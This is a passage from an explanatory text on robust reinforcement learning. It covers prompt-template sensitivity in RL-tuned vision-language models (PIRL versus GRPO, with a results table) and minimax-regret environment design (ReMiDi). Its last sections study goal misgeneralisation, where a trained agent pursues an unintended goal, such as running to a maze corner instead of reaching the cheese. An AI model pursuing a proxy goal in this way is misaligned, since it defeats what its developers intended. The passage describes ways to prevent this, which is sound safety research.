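The result follows because the policies earn the same reward on every template except $B$, where their rewards differ by $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$. If one test prompt in five uses $B$ and rewards are 0 or 1, their average test rewards differ by 0.2.

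A worst-case objective over the training templates would not break this tie, because both policies earn the maximum on each of them, but adding $B$ to the uncertainty set would. These two policies give the same answer in different formats, whereas a second proposition covers real errors. If there are finitely many training inputs and test inputs vary continuously, infinitely many rules match the correct one on every training input but are wrong on a positive share of test inputs. Tang and colleagues stress that these results concern the objective and do not predict which policy training will find.

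The paper's method, PIRL, penalises the wrong format separately, so the model can learn from a wrong answer in the right format. It also searches for small changes that lower the reward when made to the internal representation of the instructions, and penalises the model if these changes alter its predictions. The altered representations need not correspond to any real prompt.

They compared PIRL with GRPO, a standard algorithm that reinforces answers that score above the average of several attempts at the same prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy over their seven benchmarks when new templates replaced the training template.

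| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.0 points | +0.3 points |
| GRPO, one template | −2.9 points | −1.3 points |
| GRPO, five templates | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |
| PIRL | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |

The base models' scores barely changed across templates, so the sensitivity to templates arose during reinforcement learning. Training on five templates removed more than half of the loss for the first model. PIRL had the smallest average loss of the trained models, but on the medical benchmark GMAI it lost 2.7 points on both models, compared with 1.3 for five-template training. Tang and colleagues' ablation does not show that PIRL's new reward or its adversary is individually necessary once training uses several templates. The experiments are consistent with the proposition but do not show the tie it describes, because they do not compare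 policies with equal training reward.

### Agents that train against an adversary

In *unsupervised environment design*, an adversary chooses the levels on which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. It often looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the best attainable return on a level and the agent's return. If the adversary and agent reach equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

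A small example shows why such policies can tie. Some levels contain two identical doors, with a prize worth 1 behind one of them and only one chance to choose. The agent cannot do better than choose at random, so its largest regret on these levels is at least ½. The other levels are mazes that a competent agent can always solve, also for a prize of 1. An agent that solves every maze half the time has a regret of ½ there. It therefore ties with an agent that always solves the mazes, although the second agent dominates it.

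In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify this as a cause of stalled training. Once the agent's regret is within the minimax bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further. In the example, the adversary would keep offering doors, and the agent would get no more practice in mazes.

Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, requires a minimax-regret policy to also act consistently with a *perfect Bayesian* policy. In game theory, this term describes behaviour that is optimal given the agent's beliefs, even in situations that the adversary would not choose. In the example, the agent would still choose randomly between doors but would also have to solve the mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that if their algorithm, ReMiDi, converges, it returns a policy that meets this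 requirement. In their experiments, agents trained against an ordinary regret-maximising adversary stopped improving too early, while ReMiDi continued to learn.

Minimising maximum regret can also help when optimisation is imperfect. Suppose the intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, worth a reward of 1, which lies in the same corner in 99.9% of mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses only 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce it. But its regret is 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If some agent can reach the cheese in every maze, the lowest possible maximum regret is zero, so training that stops within 0.01 of that minimum would rule out the corner-seeking agent.

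Researchers call this kind of failure, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations, *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can occur when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when training approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels misgeneralised. Regret-based training methods were more robust, but they did not always find a minimax-regret policy.

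The protection in the cheese example also depends on how low the maximum regret can go. If the adversary can also choose door levels, this minimum rises to ½. An agent that runs to the wrong corner half the time when the cheese is elsewhere is then an exact minimax-regret solution. Only a further criterion, such as Beukman and colleagues' refinement, can exclude it.
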